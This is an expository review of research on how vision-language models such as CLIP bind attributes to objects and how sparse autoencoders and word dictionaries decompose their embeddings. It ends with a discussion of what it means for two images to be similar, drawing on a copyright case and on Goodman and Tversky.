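In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave models a photograph and two captions that differed only in which adjective went with which noun, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same phrase with its two adjectives exchanged. CLIP picked the right caption 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This test was part of a larger one called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). In another part, which included pairs like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", CLIP scored 61% on verbs and 56% on spatial relations.

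Standard benchmarks had hidden the problem. In these tests, a model has to find the caption of a photograph among thousands, and most models did almost as well after Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption or cut every photograph into nine tiles and rearranged them. CLIP is trained on the same kind of task. A batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in different arrangements, so a model can do well by treating each caption as an unordered "bag of words". The researchers therefore added captions with rearranged words to each batch as extra wrong answers, or "hard negatives", and called the resulting model NegCLIP.

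*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) used computer-generated pictures of coloured solids. With one object in the picture, CLIP chose the right label out of five 92% of the time. With two objects, say a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and accuracy fell to 31%. Guessing among five labels gives 20%. But a model that detected every colour and shape and ignored the pairing would rule out the other two wrong labels and guess among three, which gives 33%. CLIP's errors fit this account, since it got both the colour and the shape wrong in only 1.5% of them. (On two other sets of combinations it scored 27% and 7%.)

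Fine-tuning on such pictures raised accuracy to 87% on the training combinations but lowered it to 0.25% on new ones. A score so far below chance suggests that the model had learned to prefer labels it saw in training, because swapping the colours of two new combinations often produces combinations from the training set.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) extended this test and added ViLT, a model that processes the image and the text together instead of encoding each separately. Without fine-tuning, neither ViLT nor CLIP did well. After fine-tuning, ViLT chose the right label for 83% of the pictures in the main test of new combinations, and CLIP for 23%. So a model can learn the task from a modest number of pictures, at least if it can compare words with parts of the image before compressing either into one vector.

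### How newer models score

Better training data and larger encoders have not solved the problem. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) built a test called BISCOR-CTRL from 4,000 pairs of rendered scenes. The two scenes in each pair, like their captions, differ only by a swap, such as of two objects' colours. A model gets a pair right only if it scores both correct scene-caption matches above both mismatches.

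| | Cosine similarity | Phrases matched to regions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4% | 24.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.5% | 47.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 4.8% | 56.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5% | 44.7% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 3.8% | 52.9% |

Random scores would earn the point about 17% of the time. All five models do worse than that with cosine similarity, presumably because a model that is barely sensitive to the swap tends to score the same caption higher for both scenes.

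The last column uses the same encoders without further training. The researchers cut each image into many overlapping crops and split each caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". They then matched each phrase to its most similar crop and averaged the similarities, treating the full caption as one more phrase. Accuracy on colour swaps rose to between 77% and 97%. But when a crop contains only one object, the cropping has already separated that object's attributes from those of other objects, so the result reveals little about what the embedding of the whole image contains. Accuracy on size swaps stayed below 20%, which makes sense because a crop of a single cube doesn't show whether the cube is larger than its neighbour.

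Models seem better at binding on SugarCrepe, the older test of altered captions, if one looks only at the overall score. Some of its wrong captions are the true caption with a phrase added, and *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that a model can get nearly all of these right by preferring the shorter caption. The swaps are a better measure of binding. Miranda and colleagues report scores on the swaps of 63.3% for CLIP and 76.8% for the smaller Perception Encoder, compared with 73.0% and 84.4% overall.

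Training with hard negatives raises such scores, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of image. NegCLIP scores 76.6% on SugarCrepe's swaps but only 1.8% on BISCOR-CTRL, where four other models whose training was designed to improve composition score between 1.2% and 1.7%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes a contrastive model trained without hard negatives that improves mainly in binding attributes to objects.

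### Binding within images and within texts

When a model matches an image with the wrong caption, one of the embeddings may lack information about which attribute belongs to which object, or both may have it but in incompatible forms. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested each encoder alone to distinguish these possibilities.

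Koishigarina and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of rendered solids, and PUG:SPARE, their own collection of rendered animals. For each kind of object, they trained a probe, a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, to predict that object's colour in scenes with two objects. On scenes held out of training, the probes were right 96% of the time for CLEVR images and 95% for PUG:SPARE images. For captions, they were always right. The researchers compare these figures with the 12% expected from guessing randomly among eight colours. The probes also easily beat a stricter baseline of 50%, the accuracy of a probe that detected both colours in the scene but not which object had which.

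The researchers also trained encoders only to register which attributes were present. Probes on those embeddings still reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so a probe can recover some binding information even when training did not require it. CLIP's figures are higher, especially for images.

With more objects in the scene, accuracy fell to around 60% for images but stayed above 80% for text. A harder test was to detect whether a crowd of green spheres and red cubes contained one red sphere. Neither colour nor shape alone determines the answer. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while matching the images to captions was no better than chance.

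Why, then, does matching images to captions fail? Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the embeddings of two scenes that differ only in a swap, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the embeddings of their captions. If each scene scores higher with its own caption, then

$$(x_1 - x_2) \cdot (y_1 - y_2) > 0$$

The first difference contains only what the image encoder encodes about the swap, and the second only what the text encoder encodes. Both can be large, but if they point in unrelated directions, their dot product is close to zero. The modality gap doesn't affect this result because it cancels in each difference. Koishigarina and colleagues found such a mismatch between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes, with a cosine similarity of 0.20 for CLEVR and 0.09 for PUG:SPARE.

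If the two encoders use different directions, a linear map might align them. The researchers therefore left both encoders unchanged and replaced the score $x \cdot y$ with $x \cdot Ay$, where $A$ is a matrix trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. The table shows how accurately the models chose between the right caption and an altered one. The fully fine-tuned model in the last two rows is NegCLIP.

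| | CLIP | CLIP with linear map | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 75% |

On the rendered scenes, the map recovers nearly everything, and the similarity between the two sets of probe weights rises to 0.75 for CLEVR and 0.65 for PUG:SPARE. On photographs, it does about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but neither comes close to solving the task. The map also makes CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

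One map probably couldn't work for all kinds of scene. Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map for CLEVR on CLEVR scenes. Miranda and colleagues trained a small transformer, which is more flexible than a matrix, on CLIP's final image and text embeddings of ordinary photographs and captions. On BISCOR-CTRL, which uses rendered scenes like those in CLEVR, it scored 1.2%, no better than CLIP alone. When they gave the same transformer the separate vectors for image patches and words, from before the encoders combine them, it scored 15.1%.

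### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, asked what form the binding information takes inside an embedding. They propose a decomposition with two levels. A scene's embedding is roughly the sum of one vector per object, and each object's vector is roughly the sum of its concept vectors:

$$f(\text{scene}) \approx u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}} \approx (u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}) + (u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}})$$

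The vector for "red cube" is the average of the embeddings of all scenes that contain a red cube. A second version uses a separate average for each position, such as the first or second object in a caption. The table shows the share of variance that sums of these vectors explain, first without and then with positions, for two-object captions and for the animal pictures in PUG:SPARE.

| | Sums of objects | Sums of concepts |
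|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Random encoder, text | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| CLIP, images | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Random encoder, images | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

Objects explain more than concepts do, and with positions included the difference is 8 points for text and 13 for images. That modest remainder is where the binding has to be. Most of the variance is the same whichever way the colours and shapes go together, which helps to explain why scores based on whole embeddings are so insensitive to a swap. (The shares are higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 for image embeddings on complete grids, but those embeddings had been whitened.)

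If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' vectors, subtracting the vector for "red cube" and adding the one for "blue cube" should give the embedding of the same scene with a blue cube in place of the red one. Uselis and colleagues tested such edits by checking whether the result was nearest to the embedding of a real scene with the intended objects. For CLIP on CLEVR images it always was, and it still was 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects.

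This works only if the two objects have nothing in common. When they shared a colour or shape, like a red cube and a red sphere, the success rate on CLEVR fell from 100% to 38%, and from 98% to 10% with the larger ViT-L/14. The researchers suggest that the objects' vectors then overlap, so removing one object disturbs the other. The additive picture is therefore least accurate for scenes with several similar objects, which are common in ordinary photographs.

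A further test removed parts of the embeddings and trained new probes on what was left. Removing the concept vectors from image embeddings reduced probe accuracy on individual colours and animals from 94% to 5%, but accuracy on complete objects fell only from 96% to 85%. For text embeddings, accuracy on complete objects fell from 100% to 99%. Removing the object vectors instead destroyed both kinds of information. So CLIP's embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, in the part that a sum of concept vectors leaves out. Training is not the only source of this information, since probes on a random image encoder identified complete objects 71% of the time.

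Most of these scenes were synthetic. A small check used 625 realistic pictures from an image generator, each showing two patterned objects, such as a striped mug and a floral chair. The edited embedding was closest to the correct picture 68% of the time, compared with 0.16% expected by chance.

### A separate code for each combination

The residual for "red cube" could follow a rule that makes it predictable from how the encoder treats other red things and other cubes, or it could be peculiar to red cubes. To test this, Uselis and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of the colours and shapes in it. They left some objects out of the training scenes, then used the network to predict embeddings for scenes made up entirely of those objects. They then applied probes trained on CLIP's real embeddings to these predictions.

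The predicted embeddings contained the right concepts in 97% of cases for images and 100% for text, but the right objects in at most 17% and 21%. The object figures are the best results from varying the network's size and the share of objects in the training scenes. Two kinds of predictor based on decision trees did worse. DINOv2, which learns without captions, showed the same pattern, with 100% for concepts and 10% for objects.

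Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's map from concepts to objects is complex, meaning that it differs from one combination of concepts to the next. They suggest that this explains the mismatch between images and texts. The image and text encoders would match even on new objects if both followed one simple rule, but nothing ensures this when each learns a separate code for every combination.

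One weakness in the evidence for complexity is that the image collections contain few distinct objects (24 in CLEVR and 96 in PUG:SPARE). A simple rule might exist but be impossible to infer from so few examples. The captions had 400 distinct objects, though, and the result for them was hardly better. Uselis and colleagues also acknowledge that complexity here is relative to the predictors they tried.

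### Models that learn to multiply

Uselis and colleagues trained their own models to find out whether any model of this type can learn a general rule. Each model had two separate encoders, each with about 20 million parameters. The encoders produced one vector of 512 numbers per input, and the model compared vectors by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. One encoder received a scene of up to two objects as a sequence of symbols, and the other received the description of a single concept or object. The test scenes contained only objects that had not appeared in training.

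With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they could reliably identify new ones. With 2,500 or more, they needed about 30%. The largest case had 125,000 objects, each with three properties that could take 50 values. When the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%, accuracy on new objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect. The models recognised individual concepts much earlier. The results were similar when the scene encoder received noisy images of coloured squares instead of symbols.

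The same small predictors that had failed on CLIP worked well on these models, so the models' rule was a simple one. To identify it, Uselis and colleagues fitted formulas. A sum of concept vectors reproduced the concepts but not the objects. Adding a product fixed this:

$$f(\text{scene}) \approx \text{sum of concept vectors} + v_{\text{red}} \odot v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{blue}} \odot v_{\text{sphere}}$$

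where ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. With single numbers in place of vectors, let red be 2, blue 3, cube 5 and sphere 7. A red cube and a blue sphere give 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, while a blue cube and a red sphere give 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. The products are a special kind of interaction term. They differ for every combination, yet the model can compute them for a new object from vectors it has learned from others.

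A third formula, which multiplied the vectors of both objects together, fitted best. The vectors must also depend on whether the object comes first or second, since otherwise the product would be 2 × 5 × 3 × 7 = 210 for both scenes. Across about 500 models with different settings, those that handled new objects best were also the ones this formula fitted best. When the researchers fitted it to CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

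These models had advantages over CLIP. Their training explicitly required complete objects and included swapped objects as wrong answers, and their scenes contained only the properties in question. The experiments therefore show that one vector per scene is enough for binding in principle, but not how much data or what kind of captions a model would need to learn multiplication from photographs.

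### Is the limit fundamental?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training can fix this confusion. They claim to prove that a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can't correctly represent both the basic content of images and which attribute belongs to which object. They make the same claim for spatial relations and negation.

Kang and colleagues start from the idea that an image of a cube and a sphere should be similar to images of each alone and dissimilar to everything else. They express this as a quantity to maximise, and if the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the maximum lies at the rescaled sum of the vectors for "cube" and "sphere". An image of a red cube should also stay close to other cubes while moving towards the word "red", so they write its embedding as the cube's vector, slightly shortened, plus a multiple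 of the vector for "red". If a colour suits cubes and spheres equally well, the multiple is the same for both, so swapping the colours of the cube and the sphere leaves the image's embedding unchanged.

The second step assumes the point in dispute. If "red" adds the same vector to every object, the objects are decomposable, and the loss of binding follows directly. Kang and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and report that the two arrangements remain almost identical in simulations with added random noise. But these simulations don't test a residual that encodes binding, because such a residual wouldn't be random.

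The first step also proves less than it needs to. The conditions for representing content require only that certain similarities exceed others, and many arrangements of the embeddings satisfy them besides the one that maximises Kang and colleagues' quantity. For a finite set of concepts, a small enough shift in the embeddings leaves all these inequalities true. Their condition for separating the two arrangements requires only that the embeddings differ, and such a shift can make them differ. So the requirements don't contradict each other, although a tiny separation would be of little practical use.

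The models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch are a more practical reply. They use the kind of space Kang and colleagues describe, with one vector per input, compared by cosine similarity, and after enough training they recognise both concepts and objects in new combinations. Kang and colleagues also claim that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't help, but the linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues raised accuracy on CLEVR from 58% to 95%. Neither result bears on Kang and colleagues' claims about spatial relations and negation. They found that accuracy on two tests of spatial relations stayed near chance after fine-tuning CLIP or training a network to score pairs of its final embeddings.

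The two sides' results are easier to reconcile for existing models. Kang and colleagues keep CLIP's vectors for individual words and image patches, compute the similarity of every word to every patch, and train a small network to score the resulting grid. Training on photographs raised accuracy from 63% to 96% on a test of pairing colours with objects, and from 62% to 68% on ARO's attribute test. Miranda and colleagues also got their best results using patches and words. However, a search system must then store and compare many vectors for each image instead of one. Ordinary classification can also become less accurate, as it did on a collection of flower photographs, where accuracy fell from 68% to 44%.

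## Can concepts be found without naming them in advance?

The averaging method works only if someone first chooses the factors and lists their values. Nobody has such a list for everything a photograph can show. Another approach starts with a large dictionary of candidate concept vectors and represents each embedding using as few of them as possible. The dictionary can consist of ordinary words, or a small network can learn it from the embeddings.

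### A dictionary of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took their dictionary from the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection often used to train CLIP-like models. It contains 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases, each embedded by CLIP's text encoder. They left out near-duplicates and any phrase whose embedding was close to the average of its two words. For an image embedding $x$, the method finds the weights $w$ that minimise

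$$\lVert Cw - x \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

where the columns of $C$ are the word vectors. The first term is the error of the weighted sum, and the second is a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero. With the values of λ that Bhalla and colleagues used, 5 to 20 of the 15,000 entries remained. They ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" doesn't describe anything. To reduce the effect of the gap between images and texts, they first subtracted the mean image embedding from the images and the mean word embedding from the words.

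The resulting lists can show what a collection of images contains. In the "woman" class of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. A manual check found at least 70 such pictures among the class's 600. One can also edit a list. Setting the weights for glasses to zero in CelebA portraits lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but lowered accuracy at classifying the person's sex only from 97% to 96%.

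The weighted sums keep much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, yet they are often no closer to the original embeddings than sums over a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that most of what the sums miss is unrelated to meaning. But some of it may be meaningful, because a vocabulary of short phrases leaves out anything without a short name. Adding the class names to the dictionary significantly raised accuracy on ImageNet, which has many classes such as "red-breasted merganser".

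### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the embeddings. It is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the embedding, in which only a few units are active for any input. The encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a list of activations $z$, and the decoder turns the activations back into an approximate embedding $\hat x$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

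Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's concept vector. The vector $b$ is a common starting point, much like the mean in the averaging method, and $c$ shifts the units' scores. The function σ sets low scores to zero. In the simplest version it removes only negative scores, and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A "TopK" autoencoder instead keeps the $k$ highest scores and needs no penalty. "BatchTopK" applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated picture can use more units than a plain one.

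Suppose embeddings had three numbers and the autoencoder had four units. A photograph of a red car has $x - b = (0.6, 0.8, 0.1)$. For simplicity, the encoder scores each unit by the dot product of $x - b$ with that unit's concept vector, and keeps the two highest scores.

| Unit | Concept vector | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| car | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
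| beach | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 |
| sunset | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.44 | 0 |

The photograph becomes the list "car 0.8, red 0.6". The decoder returns (0.6, 0.8, 0), which misses only the small third number. The units in a real autoencoder have no names, so a person or program has to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

### Which concepts come back

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of MS-COCO images and captions from each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting images and text piece by piece. They compared several kinds of autoencoder with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older method that also writes embeddings as sums with non-negative weights. With the same number of active concepts, the autoencoders reconstructed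 the embeddings better for all four models. BatchTopK autoencoders did slightly better than the other kinds.

If the concepts belong to the model, a second autoencoder trained on it should find them again. The researchers trained five autoencoders with 4,096 units each on SigLIP 2, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired units across runs to maximize total cosine similarity. The average similarity was only 0.16, but 512 of the units accounted for about 99% of all activation, and their average was 0.92. The other 3,584 units therefore averaged roughly 0.05, which means that seven-eighths of the units hardly recurred across runs.

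The stable units stood for things like "red" or "two women". Many of the rare units also made sense, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but they might not appear in another run. The most active units also stayed much the same when the training mixture varied from five images per caption to five captions per image.

### Separate units for images and captions

For each unit, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated the share of its average activation that came from images. This share is 1 for a unit that responds only to images and 0 for a unit that responds only to captions. In all four models, most units were near 0 or 1, and these units accounted for almost all of the activation. A photograph of a banana and the word "banana" therefore tend to activate different units.

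To check whether these units merely encode modality (whether the input is an image or a text), the researchers tried to separate images from captions using each concept vector alone. Many vectors did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, but many of the most active ones separated the two almost perfectly. The published abstract's conclusion that the concept directions are not good classifiers of modality is therefore too broad.

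A unit can respond to only one modality even when its vector barely distinguishes images from text, because the encoder discards scores below a cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 and zebra photographs score 0.55 on a "zebra" unit while zebra captions score 0.48, the unit responds only to the photographs.

Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for links between such units with a "bridge score". For an image unit $i$ and a text unit $j$ it is

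$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where the average is over matching images and captions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the concept vectors. The score is high if the two units are active together and point in similar directions. A text unit for "banana" was linked in this way to several image units, for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up.

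In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) argue that the separation comes partly from how people train autoencoders. They prove that any dictionary that keeps the modalities fully apart can be extended so that every matching image and caption share an active concept. But the extension adds one vector for each training pair, so the theorem doesn't show that a dictionary of general concepts could do the same.

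Their practical remedy is to train on matching pairs with an extra penalty, $\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$, where $z$ and $w$ are the activations for the image and its caption. If each activates one unit with strength 1, the penalty is 1.41 when they share the unit and 2 when they don't. The method also switches off the same random units for both during training. The table shows zero-shot accuracy from comparing the lists of activations instead of the embeddings.

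| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary TopK autoencoder | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With shared penalty and switching-off | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |

The remedy recovers most of the loss on CIFAR-10's ten classes but little of it on ImageNet's thousand classes. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found more shared concepts without using pairs, by choosing units one at a time and subtracting each from the embedding before choosing the next. The first few units capture what is specific to images or to text, so later units can be common to both.

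### Does each unit have one meaning?

A unit is "monosemantic" if it responds to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the similarity of the images that activate a unit, computed with DINOv2 and weighted towards images that activate it strongly. In a study, 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more uniform, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement ranged from 56% when the two sets had nearly equal scores to 94% when their scores were far apart.

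For CLIP's final layer, the best unit of an autoencoder no wider than the embedding scored 0.57 or 0.82, depending on the type of autoencoder. The best of CLIP's own neurons, the individual numbers in its embedding, scored 0.01. Part of this difference arises because the score rescales each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1. If a neuron takes both positive and negative values, an ordinary image gets a weight of around one half. Even a neuron that responds most strongly to one subject would score low, because thousands of unrelated images also count towards its score.

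The autoencoder explained more of the variance in the embeddings when more units were active per image, but the units became less uniform and so less clear. It explained 31% of the variance with one active unit, 67% with 20, and 75% with 50.

Later work casts doubt on such scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapted a test from language models, confirmed in a user study that the test works for images, and compared it with established measures for vision autoencoders. Those measures did not agree with the test or with one another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposed a score that doesn't depend on a second model such as DINOv2, but this removes only one possible source of error.

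A more basic objection is that an autoencoder can reconstruct embeddings well with the wrong concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial embeddings of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known vectors. When all the vectors were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200, while a TopK autoencoder found nearly all of them. When some vectors were much more common than others, as concepts are in real data, TopK found 43% and the three other types of autoencoder found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. This fits the pattern in SigLIP 2, where only the heavily used units recurred.

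Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping parts of the autoencoders close to their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a high score on its own is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts. A vision autoencoder should at least beat a version of itself that is kept partly random in the same way.

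### Changing a unit to change the output

If a unit stands for a concept, turning it up or down should change the model's output. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a unit for pencils, the poem took on more of a pencil's attributes, until it was only about pencils. Lowering a unit for knives removed the knives from the chatbot's description of a photograph, but the description still mentioned the strawberries and the wooden board.

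Not all units work this well. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, turned units up one at a time and measured how far CLIP's predictions shifted towards a few words in a vocabulary of 5,000. Of 12,000 units from a late layer, 1,322 passed their threshold, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept. The proportion was similar for CLIP's own neurons, which are far fewer. A quarter of the units could shift predictions towards about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons.

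Switching off units modestly improved results on the standard tests of bias. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% on CelebA and from 22.4% to 24.6% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figure reached 36.6% if accuracy on the other groups was allowed to fall by up to four points. Concept vectors averaged from labelled photographs raised Waterbirds accuracy far more, although with other versions of CLIP. Joseph and colleagues also needed labels, because they chose the units by comparing images with and without the unwanted property. Their method helped more with images that had misleading words written on them, raising accuracy on one collection from 54% to 79%.

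People therefore tend to name the concepts afterwards. They often name a unit by finding the word whose CLIP embedding is nearest to the unit's vector, which works poorly if the unit responds only to images. When Kaushik and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder to explain a classifier for blonde hair, the leading concepts included "cactus" and "heron". *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) increases a unit's activation in the image encoder and has a language model describe the effect. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes units that are hard to interpret or steer and adds concepts that the user specifies. Naming is unnecessary if the code is already text, as in CC:DAE (Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding), a method for comparing images through their descriptions.

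### Few concepts, or one value per factor?

A factor grid assumes that every input has exactly one value for each factor, such as one colour, one object and one setting. A sparse dictionary assumes only that few concepts are present at once, so a scene can contain two colours or none, and a concept can be strong or weak. "Few" can still mean hundreds, since 300 to 700 units were active for a typical patch in the autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP's separate image patches.

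A decomposable grid is a special case of a sparse code. Each attribute-object pair in MIT-States would be the mean plus two vectors from the dictionary. But an autoencoder trained on such a grid won't necessarily find the same vectors as averaging does. With two colours and two objects, it could use "blue house" as its starting point $b$, with one unit for the step from blue to red and another for the step from house to car. Both methods would give the same vector for the difference between red and blue, but different vectors for "red".

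The choice matters for scenes with several objects. In a centred grid with only red and blue, the two colour vectors are opposites, so a scene containing both colours would get the same sum as one with no colour. A dictionary for ordinary photographs needs vectors that don't cancel. Even then, a plain list of concepts leaves out binding, which is the information about which attributes belong to which object.

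A sparsity penalty can also discourage splitting an embedding into its parts. In the small example, "car 0.8, red 0.6" has a penalty of 1.4λ. A single "red car" unit with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.0λ. If red cars are common, training may favour the combined unit, and "two women" in SigLIP 2 may be an example. Averaging avoids this because it gives every combination in the grid equal weight. We should expect the two methods to agree only when the embeddings are nearly sums, each value occurs with many others, no combination dominates the data, and the number of active units is close to the number of factors.

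It also matters whether the dictionary works for new combinations. In principle, a sparse code can describe far more concepts than an embedding has dimensions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 920 dimensions are enough to identify 100 active concepts out of a million, if no two sparse codes produce the same embedding. But this calculation assumes that we know the right dictionary.

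One experiment tested learned concept vectors on artificial data in which some concepts occurred together only in the test, never in training. Autoencoders did poorly on these new combinations. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse list of concepts didn't help, because the learned vectors pointed in the wrong directions. With the true vectors, the same search predicted whether a given concept was strongly present with about 97% accuracy. One could run a similar test on images by training an autoencoder on part of a complete grid such as PUG-Animal, then checking whether its units match the differences between averages and still work for combinations of animal and setting left out of training.

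## Why is it hard to define how similar two images are?

In 1984 the artist Saul Steinberg sued Columbia Pictures over a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson*. Steinberg had drawn a well-known cover for *The New Yorker* that shows the view west across a few blocks of Manhattan to a shrunken America and the Pacific. Columbia's poster shows the view east across Manhattan and the Atlantic to Moscow, with the film's three main characters in front. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1987), Judge Louis Stanton ruled that the two images were "substantially similar" and that Columbia had infringed Steinberg's copyright.

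Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024) use this case to motivate *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*. They see a similar style, theme and subject in the two posters but find it hard to name specific visual elements that appear in both. They therefore want a measure of "conceptual" similarity that doesn't depend on repeated elements.

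The judgment fits this purpose less well than they suggest. Stanton lists many details in the two images that could be mistaken for one another, including water towers, cars and a red sign above a parking lot. Columbia's artist had reproduced oddities in Steinberg's shadows and acknowledged using the facade of one of Steinberg's buildings. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone was free to draw a short-sighted city-dweller's map of the world. Other posters had applied the idea to other places, and Stanton saw no evidence that they infringed. A measure of shared concepts alone might not distinguish those posters from Columbia's.

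The case shows that a general rule can settle little. The legal test was whether an average lay observer would recognise the copy as taken from the original. Stanton called substantial similarity elusive and accepted that courts must decide case by case where an idea ends and its expression begins. The outcome can also depend on facts outside the images, since a court may require less similarity when the defendant admits having seen the original, as Columbia did.

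### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that "similar" means almost nothing until someone says in what respect. Any two things share some properties and differ in others. Counting the shared properties doesn't help. If every class of things counts as a property, any two things in a world of $n$ things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, because a class that contains both can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$ things. Two photographs of the same car would therefore share as many properties as a photograph and a teapot.

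Most of those classes interest no one, but which properties are important depends on the person and the purpose, so counting only the important ones doesn't settle how similar two things are. Goodman imagines three glasses, two holding colourless liquid and one holding red. The colourless pair look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of dye. To someone who is thirsty, the two glasses of water are the similar ones. Specifying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since "similar in both being water" just means that both are water.

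Goodman accepted laboratory measures of similarity between qualities such as colours when different methods give closely matching results. But he thought that these measurements create a standard rather than discover one, and that they don't determine how similar two objects are overall.

Psychologists found that people's judgements nonetheless vary in regular ways. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents two objects $a$ and $b$ by their sets of features $A$ and $B$. The similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

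$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term is for features the objects share, and the other two are for features that only one of them has. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. When people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they focus on $a$, so its distinctive features count for more and α is larger than β.

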